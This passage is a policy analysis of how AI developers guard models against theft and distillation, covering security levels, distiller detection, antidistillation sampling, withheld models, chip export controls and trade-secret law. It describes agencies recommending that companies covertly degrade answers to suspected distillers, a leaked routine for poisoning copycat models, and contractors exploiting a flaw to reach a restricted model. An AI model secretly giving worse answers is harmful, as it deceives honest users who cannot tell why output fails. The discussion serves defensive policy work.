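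Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole a year's worth of these improvements could therefore reach the same performance with about a third of the compute.

The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that nobody has all of it. The F-35 project got this protection without trying, because so many engineers worked on it. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so dividing their work slows them down. The two strictest of the five security levels also restrict researchers' lives. At the fourth, they have to report personal relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. At the fifth, they can't work on the secrets from home and may have to live on site. China's reported travel limits on AI specialists are a cruder version of the same idea.

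The experts generally agreed that the strictest measures were costly, but disagreed about whether they were worth it. Nearly all worked in security, and only one was an expert in AI research, so the study is more reliable on what protection requires than on how it affects a laboratory.

Aschenbrenner thinks companies can keep such secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms keep theirs, even though an employee could give away their methods in an hour's conversation. But these firms often pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months, whereas California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

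Other industries may soon have the same problem. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US commission that companies are writing down how they work for AI agents to use. Lohn's example is extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips. Even with stolen designs, a rival would struggle to build a lithography machine, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that exists mostly in engineers' minds. If the engineers record that experience for their agents, a hacker can steal it along with the designs.

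### Guarding the answers

Developers make money by selling their models' answers, and those answers are all a distiller needs. DeepSeek trained its smaller models on about 800,000 examples. A rival would pay $240,000 for that many if each were 5,000 tokens long and sold at $60 per million tokens, OpenAI's price for o1 in early 2025. Anthropic took in that much about every two minutes in the third quarter of 2026. It would lose little revenue by refusing to sell to distillers, but it can't easily tell which customers they are.

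In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three responses, the first of which is better detection. They suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for single subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. Distillers try to look ordinary by spreading their requests across cloud providers and resellers, some of which remove information about the user. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). That is an average of about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks.

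Even a very accurate detector would flag many honest customers, because there are so many of them. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 3,500 belong to a distiller. A detector that finds 99 percent of the distiller's accounts and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand will flag 3,465 of the distiller's accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged accounts will be honest. The company can set a stricter threshold, but then it will miss more of the distiller's accounts.

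These mistakes become more serious under the second recommendation, to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers to suspected Chinese* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want companies to do this only when they are highly confident, and without telling the user. A customer can complain about a blocked account but may never find out why subtly worse code fails.

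Researchers have found a way to make a model's answers less useful for training. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani and colleagues changed the probabilities from which a model picks each token. In simplified form,

p′(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(λ · d(w))

where p(w) is the model's usual probability for token w, d(w) is an estimate of how much training on that token would harm a student model, and λ sets the strength of the change. On mathematics problems, students learned less from the altered reasoning than from ordinary reasoning by an equally accurate teacher. But a stronger change also made the teacher less accurate.

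The earlier example about Australia shows why. The teacher gave Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. If d is 1 for Sydney and 0 for the others, and λ is 1, the probabilities become about 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02. The student gets worse training data, but the user also gets a wrong answer about twice as often. The method works better on long reasoning, where a model can often reason in an unusual way and still reach the right answer.

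Distillers can also check the answers they receive. The agencies report that Chinese companies test the quality of answers to detect this kind of defence, and switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks them. A distiller that runs every program before training on it will throw away the broken ones. Altered answers should therefore do the most damage in subjects where quality is hard to check, such as legal writing, but honest customers are also least likely to notice the problem there.

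The method may not stay secret either. Lohn says a 2026 leak of Anthropic's code revealed a routine for poisoning models meant to copy its product.

The third recommendation is for companies to share what they find. A distiller with a thousand accounts at each of three companies may not stand out at any of them, but the companies might notice the same network addresses or payment details if they compared records. They would need rules about what to share, since they would be giving customer information to competitors. A White House memo has promised to help with sharing and coordination, but Lawfare was "underwhelmed" by the specific actions the memo listed. Lohn would like CISA and the NSA to coordinate the work, but notes that CISA is short of staff after layoffs.

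Anthropic's early evidence that its defences reduce the data distillers collect by 90 percent or more suggests that such measures can help a lot. But a company that wanted 100 million exchanges and got 10 million would still have more than twelve times as many as DeepSeek used in its experiment.

### Keeping the model private

A developer that doesn't sell a model gives outsiders no answers to train on. Anthropic chose this in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. The company gave selected organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could fix their software, but didn't release the model to the public.

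Lohn warns that this gives China more reason to steal. Anyone can test a public model by opening an account, but if China wants to know what Mythos can do, "they have to steal it". The companies that use such models also hold lists of thousands of unfixed flaws, which a hacker would want too. The argument about motive is reasonable, but the likelihood of theft also depends on how much harder it is to steal weights than to buy answers. Judging by the figures above, it is much harder.

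Few models are completely private. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that several contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took the weights. But if the contractors had been working for a rival, they could have spent those two weeks collecting the model's answers.

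Holding a model back also costs money, because the developer has already paid for the training. Amodei described "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment" in the essay announcing the training delay, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic held back new models because the filters against misuse were not good enough, not because of distillation.

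Customers may also go elsewhere. Lohn says large American companies already use Chinese open-weight models because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to a developer. If the best American models are hard to get, more companies will probably do the same. A developer can reduce the loss by selling a withheld model to a few customers whose identity it has checked, or a weaker version to everyone else. Both options still give up some revenue to keep some answers away from distillers.

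### Limiting how many copies run

Export controls on chips limit how many copies of a stolen or distilled model a rival can run and how much computing power it can use to train the next one. They don't stop the rival from stealing or distilling the model.

The United States has banned the sale of its best AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the details several times. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip from its previous generation, to approved Chinese customers, but kept the newest chips off limits. Four months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that China had not bought any. The Chinese government wants its companies to use domestic chips, even if that means shortages for a while. So China's lack of chips is partly due to its own choice, as well as to American controls.

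Chinese companies have nevertheless smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips, according to Lohn. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $1 billion would buy 20,000 chips. That is enough to run 667 copies of a model at 30 chips each, or to complete the final training run of a model like Kimi K2.5 in a little over eight days. But 20,000 chips is about 0.13 percent of the 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Smuggling on this scale can supply one good laboratory, but it can't give China as many copies as the United States can run.

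Lohn thinks more spending on enforcement would be worthwhile, because the office that tracks illegal shipments is short of money and stopping even a small fraction of them would justify a larger budget. Two members of Congress have also proposed collecting information on where exported chips are, though Lohn accepts that this has drawbacks and that smugglers may find ways around it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports "holding the line on export controls" while the United States seeks Chinese cooperation on AI safety. His company, Anthropic, would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

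### What the law covers

A developer may have little legal protection against distillers beyond its terms of use. Lohn told the commission that it was uncertain whether adversarial distillation broke the laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage. The Senate had just received a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Lohn thought might help make the practice clearly illegal but might not be strong enough to deter it.

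Trade-secret law applies more clearly to an employee who takes confidential code than to a company that distills a rival's model. American law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, and the company can argue that it did this. But the same law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so using thousands of fake accounts would weaken that defence. A court would still have to decide whether answers sold to the public can contain a trade secret.

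*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) builds on the same distinction. Fedasiuk wants the United States to sanction Chinese laboratories that commit fraud on an industrial scale but leave distillation itself legal. He argues that a ban would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn the answers it buys into training data. A ban would also protect two or three leading American companies and hurt all the smaller ones that use the technique. He thinks the government already has the legal powers it needs.

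Sanctions could cut a Chinese developer off from its American customers and suppliers, but people who had already downloaded its models' weights would still have them. Sanctions would also require good evidence, and the agencies' advisory is not careful enough to provide it, because it lists models that came out after the distillation it describes. There may be better evidence, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern that a developer hides in its model's answers, and a model trained on enough of those answers may reproduce it. A developer that could show its own watermark in a rival's model would have a much stronger case than one with only a count of suspicious accounts.

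### How much protection is worth having

Aschenbrenner argues that even if security slows research, the United States is better off advancing at 90 percent of its present speed and keeping the results than advancing at full speed while rivals steal everything. A single company might still refuse to take such precautions, because it would fall behind American competitors that took none. This is a good argument for rules that bind every large developer, such as the federal security standards Lohn proposes.

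The comparison assumes that rivals get everything by copying. If they instead did all their own research and progressed at the leader's original speed, a leader that slowed by 10 percent would lose 1.2 months of its lead each year, and a four-month lead would be gone in a little over three years. If the rivals mostly copy, they will slow down with the leader, and better security will lengthen the lead. Fedasiuk, who wants action against the copying, thinks stopping it would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress", because Chinese companies also do serious engineering of their own. His view supports moderate measures more than extreme ones.

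Secrecy has sometimes made a large difference. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. A German physicist then made a similar measurement and got it wrong. The German nuclear project had no published figure to check his result against, and it turned to heavy water instead of graphite. Aschenbrenner believes this doomed the German bomb. That may be too strong, since the German project was also far smaller than the American one, but Fermi's secrecy does seem to have delayed it.

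Fermi's secret was valuable because few people were doing the experiment. Thousands of researchers now test ideas for training models, so someone else may soon find whatever one company hides. Companies that stop publishing also lose the corrections and improvements that outsiders would have made. Google's competitors gained a great deal from the Transformer paper, but Google could use all the research that others then published about Transformers.

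Strict security could also drive away the people who make a lead possible. The United States depends heavily on AI researchers who trained abroad, but its security clearances are normally open only to citizens. Requiring a clearance for all work on frontier models would exclude many of those researchers, and some would presumably go to work for a rival. Lohn takes Chinese theft seriously but still wants the United States to admit more foreign students and make them welcome.

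A company can avoid part of this burden by applying the strictest rules only to the few dozen people who know a particular breakthrough in detail. Limits on outgoing data interfere even less with research, because researchers can usually do a day's work without sending a terabyte of data out of the building. Lohn proposes that Congress require developers to show they can protect their models before taxpayers supply power and water for data centres or guarantee the loans that build them.
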